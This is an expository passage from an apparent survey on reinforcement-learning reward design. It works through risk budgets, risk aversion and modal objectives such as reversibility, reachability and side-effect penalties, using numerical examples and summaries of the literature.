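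In the first building, this behaviour takes the agent to A and keeps it there, so a reward of +1 for being in A and −1 for being in B realizes the task. In the second building, the same behaviour takes the agent to B and Alice needs the opposite reward, so no reward that depends only on the room works in both buildings.

Abel and colleagues prove the theorem only for rewards that depend on the state alone, although they suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards. Their example doesn't extend to richer rewards, because a reward of 1 for pressing the right button in each room works in both buildings. A policy order can still cause problems for them. Suppose a robot spends each day on one of two floors. Its operator is indifferent between a robot that works properly only on the first floor and one that works properly only on the second, but prefers either to a robot that never works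 properly. If the robot is on the first floor nine days in ten, the bonus for good work on the second must be nine times as large to make the first two policies equal. If it is on the second floor nine days in ten, the bonus for the first must be nine times as large. Both conditions hold only if the bonuses are zero, and then the reward no longer favors either policy over never working properly.

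A designer who can list the possible environments can at least check for this problem by combining the conditions from all of them into one linear program. Solving it will find a shared reward if one exists.

### Which premise fails

Bowling and colleagues, including Abel, reply that the two kinds of counterexample violate different premises of the reward hypothesis. The unreached-state case violates their assumption that a preference between policies depends only on the histories those policies produce, which implies that two policies with identical histories must rank equally. Their reply is convincing for this case.

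The XOR case breaks temporal indifference, under which a first step can shrink the gap between two futures but cannot reverse it. The operator prefers paper on the second floor after cans on the first, and cans after paper. Miura suggests instead that such tasks violate the independence axiom. Which diagnosis is right depends on what counts as an outcome. A coin toss between CP (cans, then paper) and PC produces the same average number of each action on each floor as a toss between CC and PP. If only those averages matter, the operator cannot consistently prefer the first toss, and independence fails. If the outcomes are whole trajectories, the two tosses differ, because the first always yields one material from each floor and the second never does. The operator can then give a utility of 1 to every trajectory with different materials and 0 to the rest. This satisfies all four vNM axioms,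 so only temporal indifference is broken.

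## Cumulative risk budgets and aversion to risk

A limit on total damage also links choices made at different times, but through a running total rather than one particular earlier action. The can-collecting robot whose operator allows three risky searches a day has such a limit. A smaller example lets us work out every relevant policy by hand.

### A three-step budget

An agent acts three times in a location that never changes. On each step it can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky action, which gives a reward of 3 and does one unit of damage with probability 1/2. The operator tolerates one unit of damage in total, and there is no discounting.

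The obvious per-step reward subtracts a fixed penalty p for each unit of damage. The risky action is then worth 3 − p/2 on average and the safe action is worth 1, so they are equal when p is 4. If p is lower, the agent always takes the risky action, which does more than one unit of damage in half of all runs. If p is higher, the agent never takes a risk and earns 3. If p is exactly 4, all policies have the same expected return, so the agent has no reason to choose one that stays within the limit. No fixed penalty works, because it subtracts as much for the first unit of damage as for the third, although the operator minds only the units after the first.

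If the agent can see a clock, it can plan one risky action and two safe ones, for a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. It can't plan two risky actions, because in a quarter of runs both would do damage. Randomizing doesn't help either, because an agent that might take a risk on either of two steps might take one on both and do two units of damage.

An agent that also remembers whether damage has occurred can do better by taking the risky action until it does damage, then switching to the safe action. It earns 5 in the half of runs where the first step does damage, 7 in the quarter where the second step does, and 9 in the rest. The average is 6.5, and the damage never exceeds one unit.

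Suppose instead that the operator limits only the average damage over many runs. Two risky actions do one unit of damage on average, so the agent can take two risks and then play safe, which earns 7. But in a quarter of runs both risky actions do damage.

| Policy | Average pay | Average damage | Runs with more than one unit of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| One risk, then safe | 5 | 0.5 | 0% |
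| Risky until damage occurs, then safe | 6.5 | 0.875 | 0% |
| Two risks, then safe | 7 | 1 | 25% |
| Always risky | 9 | 1.5 | 50% |

An expected budget limits the average across runs, while a hard budget must hold in every run. An agent can meet an expected budget with little memory. In this example, choosing the risky action with probability 2/3 on every step also earns 7, and the agent doesn't even need to know which step it is on. Under a hard budget, the agent has to keep track of what has happened, and here the stricter limit reduces its pay by half a unit. Which budget suits a task depends on whether less damage in one case can make up for more in another. A delivery company can average tire wear over its whole fleet, but a hospital can't make up for one patient's excessive radiation dose by giving another patient less.

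### Putting the remaining budget in the state

The agent needs to remember only one number, the remaining budget, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 when damage occurs. If the designer adds this number to the state, a per-step reward can subtract c for each unit of damage beyond the budget and nothing for damage within it.

Once the budget is gone, the risky action is worth 3 − c/2 and the safe action is worth 1, so the safe action is better whenever c is above 4. The agent then earns 1 on each remaining step. With the budget intact, the values follow by working backwards:

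- With one step left, the risky action is worth 3 and the safe action 1.
- With two steps left, the risky action is worth 3 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 5 and the safe action 1 + 3 = 4.
- With three steps left, the risky action is worth 3 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 6.5 and the safe action 1 + 5 = 6.

Any penalty above 4 therefore makes the 6.5 policy optimal. The threshold is the same as for the fixed penalty, but the agent now incurs no penalty until it exceeds the budget.

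This reward expresses the hard budget in the optimality sense but not in the ranking sense. An agent might follow the 6.5 policy but, very occasionally, take another risk after doing damage. An operator with a hard budget would prefer the policy with a return of 5, which never breaks the limit. Yet for any finite penalty, the riskier policy's expected return is close to 6.5 if the extra risks are rare enough, so the reward ranks it higher. A strict hard budget violates the continuity axiom, because it allows no chance of a violation, however small, in exchange for a higher return.

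### Algorithms for hard budgets

The same repair works for a large class of problems. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* for finite environments in which damage comes in whole units and every run eventually ends. For any policy that stays within the budget, however much of the past it uses, there is a policy that uses only the current state and the remaining budget, also stays within the budget, and has the same expected return.

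Their method works out which actions are safe before it looks for the ones that pay best. For each state s and action a, it calculates the minimal budget k(s, a), the smallest amount that lets the agent finish the run within its limit whatever happens:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min over actions a′ of k(s′, a′)]

Here d is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 if it can't. The maximum represents the worst luck, and the minimum represents the agent being as careful as possible afterwards. The calculation starts with every value at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. In the three-step example, k is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one on every step, so the agent may take a risk only while it has a unit of its budget left.

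The formula depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are, so the agent can learn k from few samples. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, then

(1/μ) × ln(2 × states² × actions / δ)

trials of each action in each state are enough to find all the outcomes with probability 1 − δ. For the three-step example, with four states (including the end) and two actions, 18 trials of each give 99% confidence. If the risky action did damage only once in a million times, however, the formula would require almost nine million. It also assumes that the designer can try any action in any state, as in a simulator. The method is therefore cheap for common hazards but expensive for rare ones, which are often the reason for having a hard budget.

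Castellano and colleagues compare hard and expected budgets in a problem with two actions. Going left gives a reward of 1 and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a hard budget of five, the best policy goes left five times and then right. For an expected budget of five, their formula for a policy without memory gives a 5/6 chance of going left each time. This policy exceeds five units of damage in about a third of runs. But going left exactly five times also satisfies the expected budget and gives the same average reward, so the excess comes from the lack of memory. In the three-step example, however, an agent can earn more than 6.5 only by sometimes breaking the limit.

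Robots usually have too many possible states to list in a table. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) extends budget tracking to agents that use neural networks. The method relies on the fact that if costs are never negative, the total cost can never fall. A limit on the final total is then equivalent to a limit at every step, so the reward at each step can depend on whether the total is within the limit. The equivalence fails if the agent can lower the total by repairing damage, because it could exceed the limit and recover before the end. The operator has to decide whether a temporary excess matters in that case.

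Sauté RL is a wrapper around the environment that leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations and, once the budget runs out, replaces the normal cost of each step with a large constant n. Ideally n would be infinite, but a finite n lets standard algorithms use the Bellman equation. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the ideal problem as n grows.

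In one test, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while limiting the time it spent near an unsafe angle. With the wrapper, three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test run. Versions that instead used an adjustable penalty, much like the fixed one above, sometimes exceeded it. The result is encouraging, but each trained agent made only 100 test runs, and 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In a more complex navigation task, a few runs with the wrapper exceeded the budget.

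Removing the remaining budget from the observations made the agent in a double-pendulum task use much less than its allowance and do worse at the task, like the agent that has only a clock and must settle for 5. The removal mattered much less with a single pendulum. Those runs all started from nearly the same position, so they had used about the same amount of budget at any given time, and the agent lost little information.

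Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs were between 0 and 1. A very large n is closer to a hard budget but harder to train with. The wrapper also does nothing to prevent violations during training, before the agent has learned what happens when it exceeds the budget.

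Tracking a budget can also take a lot of computation. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 10, there are only 11 possible remaining budgets. But if the agent can make 20 optional purchases with prices that are precise to many decimal places, there may be more than a million different totals. The problem itself is hard, because choosing which purchases to make within a hard budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If the budget only has to hold in expectation, the agent can randomize, and a linear program finds the best policy in polynomial time. Rounding every price up to a coarser unit makes the hard-budget problem easier and keeps the agent within the limit, though it may leave part of the budget unspent.

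### Enforcing a budget after training

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the trained agent as it is and adds a controller that can overrule it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the controller's basic threshold is

remaining budget / remaining steps.

In dense or rapidly changing traffic, the controller lowers the threshold further. If the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action exceeds the threshold, the controller substitutes a safer action. No step can then use more than the remaining budget if the estimates are never too low and an action within the threshold is always available.

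In the three-step example, the threshold on the first step is 1/3. A controller that assumes the risky action will do its worst-case damage of one unit blocks that action until the last step, and the agent earns 5. If the controller uses the average damage of 0.5, it allows the action on the second step, and again on the third if no damage has occurred, and the agent earns 6 on average. Both results are below 6.5 because dividing the budget evenly holds some of it back for later steps, when the agent may not need it.

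Tomashevskiy tested the controller in four driving simulations: merging into traffic, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Each had four versions, with conditions ranging from stable to rapidly changing. The same trained agent drove with and without the controller, and the controller reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The largest reduction was on the racetrack, from 0.0863 to 0.0032, and the smallest was at the intersection, from 0.0450 to 0.0073. The agent often drove closer to other vehicles with the controller than without, so the controller didn't simply impose wider gaps.

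However, the experiment compared the agent only with one that had no controller. It is good evidence that blocking dangerous actions prevents collisions in these simulations. The new part of the proposal is tying the threshold to a remaining budget, and the experiment didn't test whether this works better than a fixed threshold.

### Tracking an expected or average budget

An agent with an expected budget can also benefit from tracking it, but subtracting the actual damage no longer works. Suppose the expected budget is 0.5 and the agent can't avoid a first step that does one unit of damage half the time. The agent meets the limit if it does no further damage. But when the first step does damage, the remaining budget is −0.5, and a rule that permits only actions that fit within the remaining budget would permit none.

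Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, solve this by updating the budget δ differently:

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ

Q(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. The agent may take an action only if Q is at most δ. The update carries forward the spare amount, δ − Q, and adds V(s′), so at least one action is always permissible. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy that follows this rule satisfies the expected budget, although in random environments the rule may exclude some policies that would also satisfy it.

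In the three-step example without discounting, Q is 0.5 for the risky action. Each risk therefore uses half a unit of the budget, whether or not it does damage. The agent can take exactly two risks, which gives the policy that earns 7.

Brahmanage and Kumar train their agent only on recorded data. Their method learns Q and V from the recorded costs, then attaches a random but sufficient budget to each recorded step and trains an ordinary algorithm to maximize reward on the resulting data. On a benchmark of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, its average cost was below the limit in every task, and it beat all the competing methods in 16. Across the nine driving tasks, it averaged a score of 0.69 and a cost of 0.81 times the limit. The highest-scoring competitor averaged a score of 0.74 and a cost of 1.24 times the limit.

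Costs varied widely between runs. In one robot task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, which is possible only if some results were far above the limit. A budget on expected cost permits this, so the benchmark results don't suggest that the method would suit a hard budget, which every run must stay within.

A second test used about two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one ship in a simulation while the others followed their recorded courses, and it received a penalty of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In congested traffic, the agent reached its destination in 88% of runs and had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains in the recordings. One competing method reduced the rate to 11% but never reached the destination. Another had a rate of 23% and reached it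 in 73% of runs. The new method arrived most often, but its safety advantage over the captains was small, and the other ships couldn't react to the agent.

Some tasks have no natural end, and an agent that runs for ever would eventually exhaust any fixed total. A limit on the average cost per step is more suitable. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add to the state a running total z, which rises when a step exceeds the permitted rate and falls when a step stays below it. They then change the reward for a step that takes z to z′ from r to

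r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′).

The function Φ is 0 when z is negative, curves upwards when z is slightly positive and then rises in a straight line. The agent is therefore penalized for increasing an existing excess and recovers the penalty if it reduces the excess. The straight line keeps the penalty on any one step bounded, whereas the penalty in the ideal version of Sauté RL is infinite. In the sum of the agent's rewards, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total original reward minus Φ at the final value of z.

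Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the total excess cost and the reward lost while learning grow roughly in proportion to √T over T steps. Earlier computationally efficient methods had a rate of T^(2/3) under the same assumptions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively after a million steps. The guarantee applies only to environments small enough for their states to be listed in a table. The number of calculations grows with T^(5/2), which is 10¹⁵ for a million steps before multiplying by a factor for the size of the environment. The limit is also soft, because an agent that has stayed below it for a long time can use all of its unused allowance at once.

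### Why a concave reward is not enough

Aversion to risk is more gradual than a budget. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble returns 5.5 on average. Economists represent this attitude with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit of return adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of return, the certain return has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

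To build such a function into a per-step reward, the designer needs a new reward whose return G₂ equals f(G₁), where G₁ is the original return and f is the concave function. Taking the square root of each reward separately doesn't work, because three rewards of 1 would then add up to 3 but a single reward of 3 would count as only 1.73.

Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate excludes this when the discount is at least 0.5. It applies to any two per-step rewards whose returns rank all trajectories in the same order. For such rewards there are always constants a and b, with b positive, such that

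G₁ = b × G₂ + a.

The designer can rescale the return G or add a constant to it, but neither changes an agent's attitude to risk. The usual risk-averse utility functions are all nonlinear in G, so no per-step reward can reproduce them. Skalse and Abate list the exponential −e^(−αG), the power functions, the logarithm, and the quadratic G − αG² over the range where it increases.

A small case shows the reason. Let the discount be 0.5, and suppose steps of types A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Taking C once and then A for ever has a return of 2. So does taking B for ever, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A second reward that preserves the ranking has to preserve this tie. The later steps have a total weight of 1, so the new rewards must satisfy

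r(C) + r(A) = 2 × r(B).

The reward for B must therefore be exactly halfway between the other two, which rules out diminishing returns. The general proof uses the same idea. When the discount is at least 0.5, an agent can mix any two types of step in any proportion by choosing when to take each one. This produces enough ties to determine all the rewards up to scaling and a constant.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a discount of at least 0.5, but some lower bound is necessary. With a discount of 0.1, changing the three rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 1.5 leaves the ranking of all trajectories the same, because the first step on which two trajectories differ outweighs everything after it. Yet the new return is not a rescaled version of the old one. The open question makes little practical difference, since designers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more.

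The requirement of a single constant discount matters more. Bowling and colleagues' version of the reward hypothesis lets the discount depend on the step, which is enough to express exponential utility for an undiscounted sum of non-negative rewards. For example, to express the utility 1 − 2^(−G), where G is the sum of the original rewards, a step with an original reward of r gets a new reward of 1 − 2^(−r) and a discount of 2^(−r). Two steps with original rewards of 1 then have a return of ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, which equals 1 − 2^(−2). This works because, with exponential utility, an agent's past rewards don't affect which gambles it should accept.

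If an agent's utility is the logarithm of its total reward, its best choice can depend on how much it has already collected. Suppose its last choice is between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. If it has collected 0.5 so far, the certain reward gives a utility of ln 1.5 = 0.41 and the gamble gives an expected utility of 0.28. If it has collected 2, the certain reward gives 1.10 and the gamble gives 1.15. The agent should gamble only if it has collected enough, so it has to know its total so far.

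Theorem 2 also covers every sequence of states and actions, even those the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history. The designer can then choose rewards that produce any function of the original return. Skalse and Abate don't think this solves the problem with per-step reward, because such a reward works only in the environment it was built for.

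That objection is convincing for rewards that depend on a map of the tree, but adding the return so far to the state is a more general repair. If rewards are undiscounted, the designer can set each step's reward to f(new total) − f(old total). In any environment, these rewards add up to f(final total), apart from a constant. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that a risk-averse agent needs a record of its earlier rewards, but the designer can provide one.

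### When the best action depends on earlier luck

Bowling and colleagues describe a risk-averse objective that subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, and then chooses an action that pays either 0 or 1. If the two chance rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average return of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the chance reward gives a return of exactly 1 every time. With a penalty of λ per unit of variance, the two policies score

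- 1.5 − 0.25λ for always choosing 1
- 1 for choosing the opposite.

If λ is above 2, the agent should do the opposite, so it should turn down a free reward whenever it has already been lucky. As with the limit on risky searches, no per-step reward can make this the only optimal policy if the state omits the chance reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal indifference and point out that adding the earlier reward to the state fixes it.

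The repair makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't rank all policies correctly. When λ is 2, both policies score 1. A third policy always chooses 1 after a chance reward of 0, and chooses 1 half the time after a chance reward of 1. Its average return is 1.25 and its variance is 0.1875, so it scores 0.875. Under any per-step reward, even one with the whole history in the state, this policy's expected return is exactly halfway between those of the other two. If those two have equal expected returns, the third must have the same one, although the variance penalty ranks it lower.

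Variance depends on how the returns of different runs compare, so a record of a single run can't give the agent all the information it needs. Such a record is enough for a hard budget or a logarithmic utility, because these depend only on what happens within each run.

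## Objectives that depend on what the agent could have done

If an operator orders the can-collecting robot to return to its base every evening, a record of the day shows whether it obeyed. But if the order is to always be *able* to return, a record of where the robot went may not show whether it could have done so.

Skalse and Abate explain the difference using philosophy's distinction between categorical facts, which concern what is the case, and modal facts, which concern what could or must be the case. The Eiffel Tower's colour is a categorical fact, while the possibility of painting it differently is a modal one. An ordinary reward depends on categorical facts about a run, but many natural instructions depend on modal facts.

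A modal instruction can help by allowing for mistakes. Suppose an engineer trains a robot in a simulator that understates how easily the robot slips. If the robot has learned only to avoid falling, it may walk along the edge of a drop, which is safe in the simulator but not outside it. It will keep further away if it has learned to avoid places from which it could quickly fall.

### A reward that takes the environment as an input

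Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function R(s, a, τ) of the state s, the action a and the environment's transition function τ. For example, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot reach the start. The transition function determines which states those are.

Their Theorem 3 covers all modal rewards, not only the instruction about returning. Under any given transition function, some ordinary per-step reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward. But unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single per-step reward does so under every transition function.

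A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward matches its ranking in every environment, so that the modal reward's dependence on τ never matters. Both proofs are short. Once τ is fixed, R(s, a, τ) depends only on the state and action, so it is an ordinary reward. The impossibility result follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so the theorem alone doesn't show that any particular instruction can't be expressed as a per-step reward. Showing that requires an example in which the environment changes the ranking.

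### Two corridors

A robot has to deliver a parcel from a hall to the far end of a corridor, through a door that closes behind it. The door opens from the corridor side in one building but not in another. The operator assigns 1 to delivering the parcel and −2 to entering a place with no way back. For simplicity, the robot goes through the door and delivers the parcel in one step.

| Policy | Door opens from both sides | Door opens only from the hall |
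|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel, then stay | 1 | −1 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 |

A robot that delivers the parcel and stays has the same trajectory in both buildings, because it never tries the door from the far side. Any per-step reward therefore gives this policy the same return in both. Waiting in the hall also has the same return in both, so the reward must rank the two policies the same way in each building, but the operator ranks them in opposite ways. A designer who knows which building the robot is in can avoid this conflict by giving a reward of 1 for going through the door in the first building and −1 in the second.

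Making the reward depend on the entire history cannot fix this failure, because the two histories are identical at every step. A utility for whole trajectories fails for the same reason. In Abel and colleagues' example of two buildings with reversed buttons, letting the reward depend on the action as well as the room solved the problem. That kind of fix does not work here, because even a full record of states and actions does not show what options the robot had.

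The designer can add that knowledge to the state. If a sensor reports whether the door has a handle on the far side, a per-step reward can penalize the robot for going through only when there is no handle. This is state augmentation, but the new variable describes the door and not the robot's past. In a building with many doors, lifts and staircases, the state would need enough of a map to work out which places the robot could return from. Memory can help build that map, but only by providing evidence about the doors, for example if the robot has seen someone come back through one.

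### The last apple

Economists have debated a similar problem in human choice. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. This violates standard theories of choice, under which an apple that is the best of three options should still be the best after one of the others is removed.

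The guest's preferences are menu-dependent, meaning the value of an option depends on what else is available. The operator's preferences are also menu-dependent, since staying at the far end of the corridor is acceptable only if the robot could also leave.

Describing the outcomes more fully can restore consistency. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" then become different outcomes, and the guest ranks taking nothing between them. Bossert and Suzumura discuss another of Sen's cases this way. A person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The extra offer reveals something about the host, so having tea there is no longer the same outcome. Taking the last apple is arguably a different outcome too, because it leaves none for anyone else.

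In the apple example, Bossert and Suzumura propose leaving the outcomes as they are and listing the choices that a norm forbids, as pairs of a menu and an option. Here the list has one entry, taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. A guest who simply likes apples satisfies this condition at both dinners.

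Both repairs can make consistency too easy. If every outcome includes its full menu, no outcome appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. A norm that forbids everything except what the person chose also makes any behaviour consistent. The repairs are informative only if someone decides beforehand which features of the menu matter, such as whether an apple is the last one.

Full descriptions also increase the number of outcomes. With ten options, each appears on 512 possible menus, which makes 5,120 outcomes, and the completeness axiom requires a ranking of all of them. That ranking must compare many pairs of outcomes that nobody could ever choose between, such as taking the last apple and taking the same apple while another remains.

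In the corridor, a full description includes both the trajectory and the transition function. An operator who assigns utilities to such pairs can satisfy all four vNM axioms, so a modal objective is not irrational by that standard. However, evaluating a run then requires knowing the transition function. A rule about options the agent turned down earlier doesn't require this, because a history can include those options.

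### Measuring lost options

Researchers designed rewards of this kind before Skalse and Abate named them. Many were working on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. A designer cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, but can penalize it for ruling out things that were possible before.

In early work on safe exploration, the agent had to keep its starting state reachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this constraint prohibits making an omelette, since nobody can unbreak an egg. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task instead:

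r(s, a) − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes made by other people. In one test environment, it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back because the vase would have broken without the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing on that step alone. They also project both cases forward to catch delayed effects.

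The choice of the measure d also matters. If d measures only whether the baseline state is still reachable, breaking one vase has the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states. In the corridor example, where the hall and the far end are the only two states, going through the one-way door makes one of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Going through the other door has no penalty if the measure ignores how long it takes to return.

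However, relative reachability can still underestimate large losses. A hundred vases, each intact or broken, have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, and breaking the second removes half of the rest. The penalty for breaking the tenth is 1/1,024, and the total for all hundred is just under twice the penalty for the first.

Attainable utility, a measure from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces reachable states with a set of other reward functions. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could do on them. If each vase has its own reward function for staying intact, breaking any vase adds the same penalty. The designer must choose the reward functions, but the choice may not need much care. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, agents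 avoided side effects even when the reward functions were random. In Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad incentives when combined with the step-by-step baseline.

These measures concern what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. A robot with a key card loses no options when a door locks behind it, but a person without a card does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure people's ability to reach goals, using

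power = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the discounted probability that a person who has a given goal will attain it, and the sum covers all the goals the person might have. Ignoring discounting, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The AI doesn't need to know which goals people actually have, but it needs a model of how they would act on each one. The proposal is theoretical so far, and Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

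### What "able" means

Requiring certainty that the agent can return is usually too strict, because almost any machine has some chance of breaking down on the way. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require a minimum probability δ. They imagine an operator recalling the agent at a random time, and call a policy δ-safe if the agent could then get home with probability at least δ. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to check.

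Their definition applies to policies because a list of safe places isn't enough. Suppose each trip through a passage has a 1% chance of trapping the robot. If δ is 0.8, the robot can make at most 22 trips before the recall and still be safe enough. To apply this rule, an agent needs to know both the risk and how many trips it has already made.

It also isn't enough for a route home to exist, because the agent may not know which route it is. Suppose the far end of the corridor has two more doors, one leading home and the other into a permanent trap. A robot that can't tell them apart has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with probability δ, given what the agent knows.

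An operator could also test whether the robot can return by recalling it at random times and penalizing it if it doesn't come back. If the state shows when a recall is in force, an ordinary per-step reward with a large enough penalty distinguishes the two corridors. This is a practical substitute for the modal instruction, but it isn't equivalent, because it also penalizes a robot that could return but ignores the recall. It also detects a trapped robot only after it is trapped, which is fine in a simulator but defeats the purpose in a real building.

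For AI agents that use software tools, the equivalent of going home is undoing an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. A backup of a deleted web page meets the first condition but may not meet the others. Even a successful restoration can do harm. For example, replacing a file with an old copy erases anything a colleague has added since.

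An objective can also depend on how fully the agent can undo an action. *POLAR* (2026) gives an action with an exact inverse a higher score than one the agent can only compensate for, and gives a score of 0 to an action with effects outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner cannot make an action the agent has already taken easier to undo, because that depends on the tools. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents on tasks in which merely reading an item can permanently prevent a change they need to make later.

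### When the model is wrong

Any of these definitions requires a model of the environment, and averaging over uncertainty about the environment can be dangerous. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the corridor door always opens from the far side and that it never does. Averaging the two possibilities gives a model in which the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting out. The true chance is 50%, because if the door doesn't open on the first try, it never will. Moldovan and Abbeel use a counterexample of this kind to show that an average model is not enough to judge safety.

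Their solution keeps the average model but subtracts a correction for uncertainty at every step. For the door, the correction is 0.5 per attempt, so the estimated chance of returning becomes 0. This estimate is never too high, so the robot is safe. But the robot would stay out of the corridor even if the operator had set δ at 0.4, which the true 50% chance of returning satisfies.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested similar precautions with a simulated rover on Martian terrain. One comparison method required a way back but treated its model as correct, so it wrongly classified every location as reachable. Another checked for immediate danger but not for a way back, and the rover soon had no safe path to its next target. The full method explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic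 Markov Decision Processes* (2019) is more cautious. It permits an action only if the agent can recover from every outcome consistent with what the agent knows.

Waghmare and Sufi apply the same caution to software by treating any unfamiliar action as irreversible. Their registry rates how reversible actions are across 536 tools, and these ratings are easy to get wrong. A human reviewer with AI assistance checked 148 of them and agreed with 75. In 67 of the others, the reviewer rated the action harder to undo than the registry listed it. The reviewer was one of the authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figures don't measure the registry's accuracy. In a separate test, however, the documented way to undo one supposedly reversible action did not restore everything when a merge of two versions was in progress.

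### Letting the reward consult a learned model

A defender of per-step reward can reply that nobody has to work out the options by hand. The agent can learn how to get home, and its reward can depend on what it has learned. Skalse and Abate sketch a method of this kind. Alongside its main task, the agent learns V(s), the highest expected return it could get from state s if its only task were to reach the start. The main reward for a step to s′ can then be

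R × tanh(V(s′))

where R is the ordinary reward for the task. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, so the agent gets no reward for moving to a place with no way back.

The corridor shows a problem with this formula. Suppose the reward for reaching the start is 1 for every step that ends in the hall, with a discount of 0.99. At the far end, V is 100 if the door opens from both sides and 0 if it doesn't. Delivering the parcel therefore earns 1 in the first building and 0 in the second. But waiting in the hall also earns 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid getting trapped. If R is −1 for every step until delivery, the result is worse, because moving to a place with no way back cancels the cost. Subtracting a penalty avoids both problems. With the reward

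R − 2 × (1 − tanh(V(s′)))

and the original R of 1 for delivery, the agent should deliver the parcel in the first building and wait in the second.

This reward is consistent with Theorem 3 because it is an ordinary per-step reward for that building once the agent has learned V. In another building, the same formula produces a different reward. The designer writes only one formula, which answers Skalse and Abate's complaint that listing the safe places is laborious. But V depends on the transition function, so the formula is a modal reward.

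Learning V safely is the harder test for the agent. If its initial estimate for the far end is low, it will stay in the hall even when the door opens from both sides. If the estimate is high, it will go through and may find out too late that it cannot get back. Skalse and Abate expect their method to find the right values if the agent keeps exploring every state, which a trapped agent cannot do unless someone resets it. They also worry that an agent focused on its main reward may neglect the parts of the environment it needs to learn about. In the corridor, for example, a robot that has delivered its parcel has little reason to try the door.

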